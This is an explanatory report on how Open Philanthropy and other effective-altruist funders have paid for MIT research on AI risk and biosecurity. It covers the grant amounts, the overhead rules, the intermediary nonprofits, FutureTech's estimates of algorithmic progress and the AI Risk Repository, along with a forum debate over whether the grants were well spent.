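# Effective-altruist philanthropy and MIT's research on AI risk and biosecurity

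## The funders, the MIT groups and how the money reaches them

Since 2019 a few donors connected with effective altruism have paid for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of global harm. The research covers advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and pandemics, whether natural or deliberate. The largest of these donors is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its direct awards to MIT in these fields total about $27.7 million, roughly three-quarters of which went to one group that studies trends in AI and computing. Smaller sums reached MIT researchers and students through outside nonprofits, and a separate organisation, the Future of Life Institute, has paid for a PhD fellowship at MIT.

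Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. It took shape around 2010 among Oxford philosophers and American charity analysts, and its first recommendations mostly concerned global poverty. Part of the movement later began to prioritize preventing global catastrophes, arguing that a large enough disaster would harm everyone alive, and perhaps everyone who would otherwise have lived later, while very few donors pay to prevent one. Critics mostly object that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, so a small change in a guess can reorder all the priorities. Because a neglected risk has few specialists, a donor who wants university research on it often has to pay for new researchers first.

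### The funders

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between that foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy finds and investigates possible grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy operated mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", its communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

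The organisation changed its name on 18 November 2025 to reflect its attempt to advise other rich donors as well. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that other donors had contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025. It turned its programme areas into funds that outside donors can join. Good Ventures remains its main source of money, and Coefficient Giving expects that partnership to grow.

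Open Philanthropy grew up inside the effective altruism movement and funds a good deal of it. In 2022 its website listed "Effective Altruism Community Growth" among its focus areas, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy counts the movement's community among the causes that Tuna and Moskovitz support. It also chooses causes by criteria that are standard in the movement: how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money would help. But it also pays for housing reform and laboratory science, and its staff answer to their donors. A handful of professionals who mostly share the movement's way of thinking, rather than the movement itself, decide which grants Open Philanthropy makes to MIT.

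Two other funders belong to the movement with few caveats. The Long-Term Future Fund is one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which pool money from many donors. Its managers make mostly small grants, often to individuals. The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It drew its staff from the movement and ended when the exchange collapsed that November.

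The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) only overlap with effective altruism. The fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and many of its recipients also receive effective-altruist money. FLI is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its co-founders include Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. It became wealthy in 2021 through a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum, who has since broken with the institute. FLI shares concerns and some donors with effective altruism but makes its own decisions. Some of the AI fellows Open Philanthropy chose in 2022 already held FLI's Buterin postdoctoral fellowships, and the two organisations each paid half of their funding.

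### The MIT groups

Neil Thompson leads FutureTech, which models the trends and impacts of AI and computing. Aleksander Madry's laboratory received money from Open Philanthropy for work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its input to fool it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group studies how people and AI systems interact as part of its work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. MIT AI Alignment is a student group whose members research how to reduce risks from advanced AI.

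The fifth recipient is Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's biology group at the MIT Media Lab. Esvelt's first award from Open Philanthropy, in March 2019, covered global catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. The second, which appears in Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt's Research (2021)*, covered only biosecurity.

### From recommendation to laboratory account

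At Coefficient Giving, most awards begin when an investigator identifies a promising researcher, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, a full investigation follows, in which the researcher explains the planned work, the case for it, the likely difficulties and what grants of different sizes would pay for. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, this typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. Renewals can skip the opening stage if the new sum is not much larger than the old one.

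The investigator then writes up the full case, and the leadership approves or rejects the grant, often within a week or two. More than 99.5% of grants approved at this stage have gone on to receive money.

Legally, though, the leadership has only approved a recommendation. Coefficient Giving LLC, the company that employs most of the staff, generally doesn't pay grants itself. It passes the recommendation to an affiliate or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account inside a public charity whose donor advises on where the money goes. That organization does its own legal checks and then pays the grant. This is why the public entries use the wording "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of", and why an award letter may carry the name of an organization the researcher has never heard of. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to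 payment was 50 days for American universities and 22 days for other American nonprofits.

When MIT receives a grant, administrators open a separate account for the project, keep its money apart from other sponsors' money, and allow only expenses that fit the award. The head of the laboratory can then use the account to hire people, buy equipment and travel. Most awards have a termination date, and by then the laboratory must have spent the money or signed contracts to spend it. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the laboratory returns any money left over unless the funder agrees to an extension.

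Coefficient Giving's oversight during a grant is light, and by default it asks for no formal written report. The investigator calls the grantee or sends a form, commonly every six months, and opens a new investigation when a renewable grant nears its end. These are the current rules, and the older MIT awards may have had somewhat different terms.

### Grants and gifts

A donor can give a laboratory the same sum as a grant or as a gift, and the choice affects what the laboratory can do with the money. *Gifts vs. Grants*, an MIT training session by Canizares, Nessralla and colleagues (2017), explains how the university tells them apart. Signs of a grant include a specific statement of work, a detailed budget, a right to audit the books, promised results, rights to inventions, and an end date after which unspent money goes back to the donor. With a gift, the donor may name a topic but sees only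 a rough budget and receives a general letter about how the money was used. The laboratory has no deadline and does not have to return unspent money.

The legal idea behind this comes from a 1960 tax case, *Duberstein*, in which the US Supreme Court said that a gift essentially comes from "detached and disinterested generosity" and declined to define it further. MIT's lawyers mainly ask whether the donor expects an economic return. If a donor wants regular meetings with the researchers and a detailed account of spending, but no economic benefit, the money falls into a middle category that MIT does not consider a gift but charges at the rates it uses for gifts.

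Those rates are usually lower, by an amount that depends on what the laboratory spends the money on. In 2017 MIT charged research grants 59% for overhead on most of their direct spending. It charged gifts no overhead on faculty salaries, 10% on graduate research assistants, materials, travel and equipment, and the full 59% on the salaries of research and administrative staff. A gift therefore saves much more overhead for a professor who uses it to support students than for a group that relies on research staff.

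Open Philanthropy described both of its 2025 awards to MIT, $3.6 million for FutureTech and $264,000 for Sculpting Evolution, as gifts. Neither has a stated term. The previous FutureTech award, in Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2023)*, was a four-year grant. MIT classifies awards by the terms of the agreement, not the donor's wording, so the label does not show how the university treated the money. If MIT recorded the two awards as gifts, the groups can carry the money over from year to year and move it between projects on the same subject. The money would also be harder to trace, because MIT records research gifts under contributions and excludes them from its research revenue.

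### Indirect costs

A research project shares buildings, electricity, data storage, safety officers and accountants with every other project on campus. Universities call the shared expenses indirect costs, or overhead, and recover them as a percentage of a project's direct costs, such as salaries and supplies. MIT (2026) puts indirect costs at 29 cents of each federal research dollar on its campus. About 19 of those cents go to facilities and equipment and about 10 to administration and other services.

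The federal government pays its share of overhead through a rate that it negotiates with each university and audits. At MIT the rate for most federal research on campus is 62% in fiscal 2026, and provisionally in 2027, according to MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. It was 55.1% in fiscal 2022, the year of Open Philanthropy's largest award to the university. The rate applies to only part of the direct costs, excluding tuition, equipment, rent and most of the money that MIT passes on to other institutions. As a result, although the official rate was 59% in fiscal 2025, overhead was only about 41% of direct costs, or 29 cents for every 71 cents.

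Coefficient Giving pays universities far less than either figure. Under Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs*, overhead may not exceed 10% of direct costs, and its guidance to institutions calls the limit non-negotiable. The base matters, because 10% of direct costs is less than 10% of the whole grant. If T is the total, then

direct costs = T / 1.10, and indirect costs = T − (T / 1.10).

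The largest award, Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*, was $13,277,348 over four years for Thompson's group. If overhead was at the cap of 10% of direct costs, about $12.07 million was for direct costs and $1.21 million for overhead.

If the federal rate of 55.1% had applied to every direct dollar, only about $8.56 million of the same total would have been left for the research. The cap puts $3.5 million more into the research, which explains most of its appeal to the donor.

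On $12.07 million of direct costs, MIT would receive about $5.4 million less in overhead at 10% than at 55.1% over the life of the award. That estimate is too high, since some of the spending will have fallen outside the base to which the 55.1% rate applies. At 41%, the average for MIT's federal research in 2025, the gap would be about $3.7 million. A computing group spends differently from a biology laboratory, so the true figure could be a fair amount higher or lower, but it is very likely in the millions.

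MIT does not waive or reduce overhead on any sponsored research project, so other funds must cover the shortfall, according to MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs*. Part comes from a central allocation and part from the department or laboratory, and researchers must request both before they submit a proposal. The central money is intended for faculty members, although deans may make exceptions for others. Since fiscal 2024, MIT has divided the central money among its schools each year, and the schools have distributed it to their departments, according to MIT (2025).

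Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT's business school, said in Statecraft's *How to Save Science Funding* that a low-overhead foundation grant needs special authorisation from the provost, who does not always give it. A provost who approves the grant can draw on a special fund, which Azoulay presumed the endowment supports. So an outside donor who wants to back a group at MIT normally also needs MIT to agree to help pay for the work.

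It is debatable whether this amounts to a subsidy from MIT to the donor. MIT insists that unreimbursed costs do not go away and that they put pressure on tuition or on the research itself. Azoulay took universities' complaints about overhead losses with "a huge grain of salt", since administrators have every incentive to make them. He also gave two reasons to give the shortfall less weight. First, foundations let researchers budget some things as direct costs that the government would count as overhead, such as time on a shared instrument, which makes up part of the missing money. Second, much of the infrastructure already exists, so it makes sense to let other funders use it. The second reason seems stronger for FutureTech, which needs offices and computers, than for a biology laboratory with benches to run and hazardous materials to manage.

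Open Philanthropy's limit on overhead was ordinary among foundations. Carnegie Mellon University's list for its own researchers puts the Gates Foundation's rate at 10% for American universities and the Ford Foundation's at 20%. The Hewlett Foundation's *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work* describes a policy of 10% of the total grant, or about 11% of direct costs. In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health tried to cap its own overhead payments at 15%, arguing that universities already accept rates that low from foundations. As of August 2025, lawsuits had held up the change.

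### Intermediaries

Some of the money for MIT groups goes to nonprofits that spend it on the groups' behalf. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) does this for university researchers who work on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to BERI, totaling $451,571 over two years, for its collaboration with Sculpting Evolution, and another $100,000 for the same group. BERI also received $30,000 over three years from Open Philanthropy for the Algorithmic Alignment Group, following an earlier award in March 2024. Another nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, received $612,470 from Open Philanthropy for MIT AI Alignment's running costs and office space.

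Under the rules above, a nonprofit typically receives its money four weeks sooner than a university does. It may usually charge 15% for overhead, compared with 10% for a university, and a small office is much more likely to cover its real costs at 15% than MIT is at 10%. Nobody needs the provost's permission, and a nonprofit can hire a contractor or rent a room without going through university purchasing. This helps a laboratory in a hurry, and it helps even more with a student group, which has no research account. The drawbacks of using a nonprofit are that another organisation takes a share and the money never appears in MIT's accounts.

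Universities can act as intermediaries too. Open Philanthropy recommended $890,000 over three years to the Media Lab for research on DNA synthesis screening, which means checking synthetic DNA orders for sequences from dangerous organisms before they are filled. The money was also meant for researchers at Aarhus University, Northeastern University and the Weizmann Institute of Science. Under the current policy, a university in MIT's position cannot charge overhead on the money it passes on.

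### Open Philanthropy's direct awards to MIT

The table lists awards for work on catastrophic risk that name MIT or its Media Lab as the recipient. A dash marks a missing date or term.

| Recipient at MIT | Date | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech (Thompson) | November 2020 | $550,688 | — |
| FutureTech | March 2022 | $13,277,348 | 4 years |
| FutureTech | July 2023 | $2,911,324 | 4 years |
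| FutureTech (gift) | 2025 | $3,600,000 | — |
| Madry's laboratory | Between November 2020 and November 2021 | $1,430,000 | 3 years |
| Sculpting Evolution (Esvelt) | March 2019 | $1,000,000 | 2 years |
| Sculpting Evolution | March 2021 | $1,000,000 | 2 years |
| Sculpting Evolution | December 2022 | $2,648,881 | 3 years |
| Sculpting Evolution (gift) | By July 2025 | $264,000 | — |
| Media Lab, DNA synthesis screening | — | $890,000 | 3 years |
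| Course development (Michael Specter) | November 2021 | $85,000 | — |
| **Total** | | **$27,657,241** | |

FutureTech's four awards come to $20.3 million, or 74% of the total, and its 2022 grant alone is 48% of the total. Esvelt's group and the screening project together have $5.8 million, about 21%. Madry's single grant makes up 5%.

The total is a minimum. A search for MIT by name in Open Philanthropy's database would have missed every biosecurity award in the table, because those were listed under the Media Lab, which had its own heading. The same search would have returned a $3.1 million grant for pneumonia diagnostics at MIT's Koch Institute for cancer research, which is excluded here because it is a health grant.

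Other sums are harder to determine. Hadfield-Menell was one of about two dozen recipients of a combined $14,459,002 in April 2022, but Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives no breakdown, so his share is unclear. A search by university also misses payments to individuals, which can exclude awards arbitrarily, as with Michael Specter, who taught a course at MIT with Esvelt. The first award for his teaching, $85,000 in Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Course Development Support*, went to MIT and is in the table. The next two went to Specter personally and are not in the table: $110,000 in September 2022, in Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT*, and $60,000 a year later, in Good Ventures' *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT (2023)*. Open Philanthropy also usually published nothing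 about work it paid for through contractor agreements.

Even the listed amounts can change. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* lists FutureTech's first award as $275,344. Open Philanthropy doubled the amount in its own entry to $550,688 in October 2021, but the Good Ventures page still shows the old figure. The listings also record what a funder agreed to pay, so they would not show any money that a laboratory later returned.

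The public record of grants is less complete from 2025. That July, the only MIT grant among the newest entries in Open Philanthropy's database was the $264,000 gift to Esvelt's group. In November, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and explained that its new website would show a selection of featured grants for each fund instead of a single shared database. No later award to the MIT groups has come to light, but this is weaker evidence that none was made than it would have been a year earlier. Coefficient Giving was still funding AI safety research at universities in December 2025, when two Canadian professors received $412,500 over two years, according to one of their universities, in University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

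## Neil Thompson's FutureTech group and the study of AI trends

FutureTech's computer scientists, engineers and economists study how fast computing and AI improve, what drives the improvement and how it affects the economy. Neil Thompson, the director, has a doctorate in business and public policy and taught innovation and strategy at MIT's business school before starting the group. FutureTech is part of both the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the Initiative on the Digital Economy. Open Philanthropy has made four awards to the group, totaling about $20.3 million. The group did not use the name FutureTech until the second award.

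### Four awards

In November 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $550,688 for three projects. Thompson was to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, collect data on how well machine-learning methods perform and how much computing they use, and estimate what it costs to build systems with deep learning, the technique behind nearly all recent AI.

The March 2022 grant was 24 times as large and far less specific. Open Philanthropy wrote only that Thompson would use the $13,277,348 to hire staff and expand the laboratory's work over four years. Thompson used it to launch FutureTech. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, describes a project to learn how progress in computing creates economic growth. The starting point was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Chipmakers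 are now running into physical and economic limits. Thompson had earlier traced advances in weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding to cheaper computing.

When MIT announced the grant, the only risks it mentioned were to economic growth. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The two descriptions can both be right, since a good estimate of how fast AI is improving is useful to people worried about jobs and to people worried about extinction. But they create different expectations of what the money should produce, which led to much of the later argument about the grants.

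Open Philanthropy added $2,911,324 over four years in July 2023 and a $3.6 million gift in 2025, both broadly for modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing. If FutureTech spent the grants evenly, the 2022 award was worth about $3.3 million a year and the 2023 award another $0.7 million. After overhead, $3.3 million would pay for perhaps 20 people at $150,000 each, including benefits, if the rest all went to staff.

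The group clearly grew, though no year-by-year headcount was found. In 2024, *MIT FutureTech are hiring for a Head of Operations role* advertised a job managing the group's project staff for $97,150 to $162,640 a year. The job had a one-year term that depended on grant funding, even though the group then held two four-year grants. By August 2026, FutureTech had an operations team that coordinated grants and hiring, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's staff profile *Samuel Brown*. Its AI risk project alone had a core team of eight, three of whom also worked at the University of Queensland, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*.

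The group has funders besides Open Philanthropy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) credits the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft with funding two of its authors. Those amounts are not public, so Open Philanthropy's share of the group's budget is unclear.

The four-year 2022 grant ended around March 2026, and no renewal has come to light. FutureTech did not visibly shrink. It launched a newsletter, MIT FutureTech's *Mixture of Experts*, early in 2026 and kept publishing papers and updating its databases. This is weak evidence that the group can manage without the donor, because the 2023 grant runs until about mid-2027 and the 2025 gift, which may have no deadline, equals roughly 13 months of spending at the 2022 grant's rate. Any funding shortfall would therefore be more likely to show in 2027 than in 2026.

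### Separating better algorithms from more computing

FutureTech's best-known research tries to separate two causes of progress in AI: developers buy more training compute, and they find better ways to use it. Training compute is the arithmetic needed to adjust a language model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model gets better at predicting text. Improvement from better use of compute is called algorithmic progress, and it is hard to measure because newer models are usually also bigger.

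Researchers get around this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to past results that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. A widely used version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

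This formula has no date in it, so a model of a given size should do equally well in 2015 and in 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the date by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of algorithmic progress. Comparing two models of different sizes from the same year helps identify α and β. If a later model has the same size and data as an earlier one but makes smaller errors, the fit attributes the difference to a and b.

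Effective compute combines the two causes. It is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed, using the algorithms of the reference year, to get the same result. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given performance every h months, then after t months

effective compute = physical compute × 2^(t/h).

Suppose the compute needed to train an equally good model halves every 8 months, and a model takes 1,000 units to train today. After two years, or three halvings, an equally good model will take 125 units. A developer who still uses 1,000 units will then have 8,000 units of effective compute. One who buys ten times as much hardware time will have 80,000, an 80-fold increase, with a factor of ten from spending and eight from algorithms.

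Two years of algorithmic progress would amount to a factor of 28 if the halving time h were 5 months, but only about 3.3 if it were 14 months.

### The 2024 estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They compared the models on three standard collections of text and tried about 90 versions of their formula, checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They put the doubling time under Moore's law at two years.

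If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms. The largest algorithmic advance they studied was the transformer, the 2017 design that most language models now use. They estimated that it was equivalent to 7.2 times more compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, with an uncertainty interval of 3.3 to 46 times.

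The 22,000 figure is less certain than the halving time. Ho and colleagues observed no gain of even 10,000 in their data. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a tiny model as in a huge one. They warned that this might be false, and versions of the formula that relaxed the assumption fit the data nearly as well. Nor could they separate progress in the use of parameters from progress in the use of training text, as only the combined rate was statistically significant.

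### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Thompson and colleagues tested the assumption by experiment. They trained small models with and without certain innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, the innovations they tested reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Even with published estimates added for innovations they did not test, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100, which left most of the 22,000 unaccounted for at small scales.

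They then compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew as the models improved, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. This happens when two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the LSTM's error falls with compute C as C^(−p), and the transformer's falls faster, as C^(−q), then the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(q/p − 1). A single number for the advantage therefore only makes sense at a stated amount of compute.

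Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023. At that level, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, so that multiplied gains add up. This reconstruction still differs from the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5.

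The result is a very long extrapolation from small experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the result depends heavily on how LSTMs would behave at sizes where hardly anyone has tuned them. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for a majority of the gains when the researchers varied the gap between the exponents by 25%, which gives the result some support. But the researchers ran no experiments on training data, which could explain some of what is missing, and they included no innovations after 2023. The general finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore much better supported than the factor of 352.

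The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. For example, a series of ever-larger models that combine a transformer with a later innovation called mixture of experts would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant twofold.

The paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so it is clearly a product of the grants. The 2024 paper is harder to attribute to them because its opening acknowledgements thank colleagues for comments but name no funder.

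A second FutureTech study looked at newer models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They wanted to know how much of a company's success comes from compute, how much from methods that everyone shares, and how much from methods of its own. Their equation is

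log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect measures shared progress, and dividing it by 0.79 converts it to an equivalent increase in compute on a log scale. The effect is 0.69 for the last period, so the shared gain since the first period is equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). Over roughly the same time, the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Efficiency matters far more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold.

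The finding about compute is better supported than the factor of 7.5. The period effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows essentially no further shared progress after about mid-2024. Among the ten major developers alone, the last period's effect was less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The training compute figures for some leading commercial models are also outside estimates, although the main pattern held when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models.

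A larger limitation is that the researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become a major way to improve performance. When they added the ten such models they had found, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale, though scale remained the main driver. The study is best read as an account of the period up to early 2025. Its funding declaration reads "Not applicable", so we cannot count it as a product of the grants either.

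### What scale dependence means for extreme risk

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve their own algorithms very quickly on existing chips, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether better algorithms help without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats as conclusively shown the claim that past algorithmic progress helped more at large scales. In an extreme version of its model, even much better algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had enough compute to use them.

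"Conclusively" is too strong for experiments on such small models, and the implication is less reassuring than it appears. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress by putting many tests on a common scale, points out that the gain from new algorithms at a fixed compute budget could grow substantially with the size of that budget. The companies most likely to automate AI research already have the biggest budgets, so this dependence on compute might slow them much less than it slows everyone else.

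Governments could regulate dangerous AI by monitoring any training run above a set amount of compute, but algorithmic progress weakens such a threshold because it lets developers build equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues among its sources for a rate of algorithmic progress of 3 to 60 times a year, and warns that limits on compute could eventually become unworkable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a rate of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, which is about what Ho and colleagues' confidence interval implies.

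If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers gain less from new algorithms than these rates suggest, and compute limits should hold for longer. The 50-fold reduction in compute that Mertens and colleagues found for small models suggests the opposite. The two results may be compatible, because companies often train small models on better data or on the output of larger "teacher" models, and the study's compute figures exclude the teacher's. For a regulator, though, a small model's capabilities matter whether or not it learned from a larger one. FutureTech's work has clarified the question of how long compute limits will hold but has not settled it.

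### The AI Risk Repository

The grants also paid for the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks that other authors have described. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving and states that the funder had no role in the research or the reporting.

The team began in April 2024 with a search for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The search and follow-up produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers read titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records to the front. They stopped after 7,945 records, having met their stopping conditions, which included a run of 50 irrelevant records. One paper they knew to be important had still not appeared, so they switched to a different model, and it appeared within the first two records. Forty-three documents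 qualified, including some found through citations and expert suggestions. Readers and experts have since recommended another 122, and the team accepted 31.

Researchers copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents into a spreadsheet, staying close to the original wording. To sort them, the team started with two existing classifications, coded a sample of risks and revised the categories where entries did not fit. They repeated the coding and revision until the categories were stable.

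One of the resulting classifications sorts harms by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they occur before or after the system's release. The other sorts them into seven domains, such as privacy or misinformation, and 24 subdomains. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain, for example, would be an intentional harm caused by a human after release, in the subdomain for large-scale disinformation.

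The database is most useful for showing what writers on AI risk tend to leave out. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. About 62% of the classified risks arise after an AI system is released and 13% before. Only 7% of the documents discuss risks from many AI systems interacting, and 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems.

But many of the 1,725 entries describe the same danger, so the total is not a count of separate risks. The database also does not record how likely or severe a risk is, a serious gap for a donor who cares mainly about catastrophes. The researchers' own examples of AI risks range from plagiarism to pandemics, and each would have its own row. Usually only one person coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would assign the same categories.

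The repository has more than doubled since its launch in 2024, when MIT CSAIL announced a database of over 700 risks. A December 2025 revision added nine documents and about 200 risk categories, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The project has also grown into a wider programme, the AI Risk Initiative, which tracks AI incidents and reviews how companies respond to risks. The initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have sorted more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by the risks they cover, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

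Many people use this work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations, including in two editions of the International AI Safety Report. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, based its list of risk controls partly on the repository. It is much less clear whether the work has led anyone to prevent a harm or change an important decision. A shared vocabulary mostly helps indirectly, so such effects would be hard to show even if they had happened.

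### Links with Epoch AI

Epoch AI is an independent research organisation that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress. It overlaps with FutureTech in subject, staff and funder. The 2024 paper on algorithmic progress had nine authors, of whom seven listed Epoch as an affiliation and three listed FutureTech. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its two lead authors, listed both. Epoch hosted the paper's data and code, and Thompson has served as a research adviser to Epoch. In 2026, Mertens and colleagues used Epoch's data on commercial models.

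One critic counted about $9.1 million in Open Philanthropy grants to Epoch by July 2024. A joint paper can therefore be credited to two separate grants from the same donor, and anyone adding up results grant by grant will count it twice. The affiliations on the 2024 paper suggest that Epoch did more of the work, though they do not show who did what.

FutureTech challenged the joint result despite this closeness. Thompson co-wrote both the 2024 estimate and the 2025 paper that accounts for only part of it and disputes one of its central assumptions.

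### Was $16.7 million well spent?

In July 2024 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, questioned the first three grants, totaling $16.7 million. In *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?*, defun (2024) had read most of the group's research and could not see why Open Philanthropy thought funding it was a good use of money. The post singled out two papers by Thompson, one from 2020 on the computational limits of deep learning and another from 2024 that modeled the cost of building computer-vision systems. The user considered the 2024 paper irrelevant to existential risk.

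Peter Slattery, who had joined FutureTech and later became the first author of the repository paper, replied that Open Philanthropy had funded neither paper. He said the grants were for modeling AI trends, which he described as somewhat upstream of safety, and that much of the work had not yet appeared because the grants paid out over several years. Another commenter, Peter Barnett, agreed with defun that the two papers were flawed and of little use for extreme risk, but noted that Open Philanthropy was not in their acknowledgments. Barnett had a much higher opinion of other work by Thompson, including the 2024 paper on algorithmic progress. defun answered that the 2024 paper was really Epoch's, and that Epoch had produced excellent research for much less money.

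The most detailed defense came from a commenter called aogara, who had once applied for an internship at the group. He ranked a related FutureTech paper on computer vision among the ten best recent papers on the economics of AI. Earlier researchers had often just asked people which tasks AI could do, while FutureTech modeled whether a firm would save money by automating a task, which is closer to the decision firms face. aogara doubted that expert forecasters would learn much from the work, and expected it to benefit policymakers, economists and journalists more. Even he was surprised by the size of the grants, since economics research is usually cheap.

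The replies were right about timing, since the repository came out about a month later and the experiments on scale dependence followed in November 2025. The point about acknowledgements is weaker, because one of the three aims of the 2020 grant was to estimate the costs of deep-learning projects, and the computer-vision paper does almost exactly that. Regardless of who paid for the paper, defun chose a fair example of the research Open Philanthropy wanted from Thompson.

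Acknowledgements are also an imperfect guide to what a grant for staff has produced, as the funding statements of the four main outputs show.

| Output | Funding statement |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, algorithmic progress | No funder named in the opening acknowledgements |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale dependence | Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures; Sloan Foundation and Microsoft for two authors |
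| Mertens and colleagues, company differences | "Not applicable" |
| Slattery and colleagues, AI Risk Repository | Coefficient Giving |

The study of company differences has three authors, who all work at MIT and were presumably paid for their work. Given the declaration, the study can't be credited to Open Philanthropy, but the grants may still have contributed to it.

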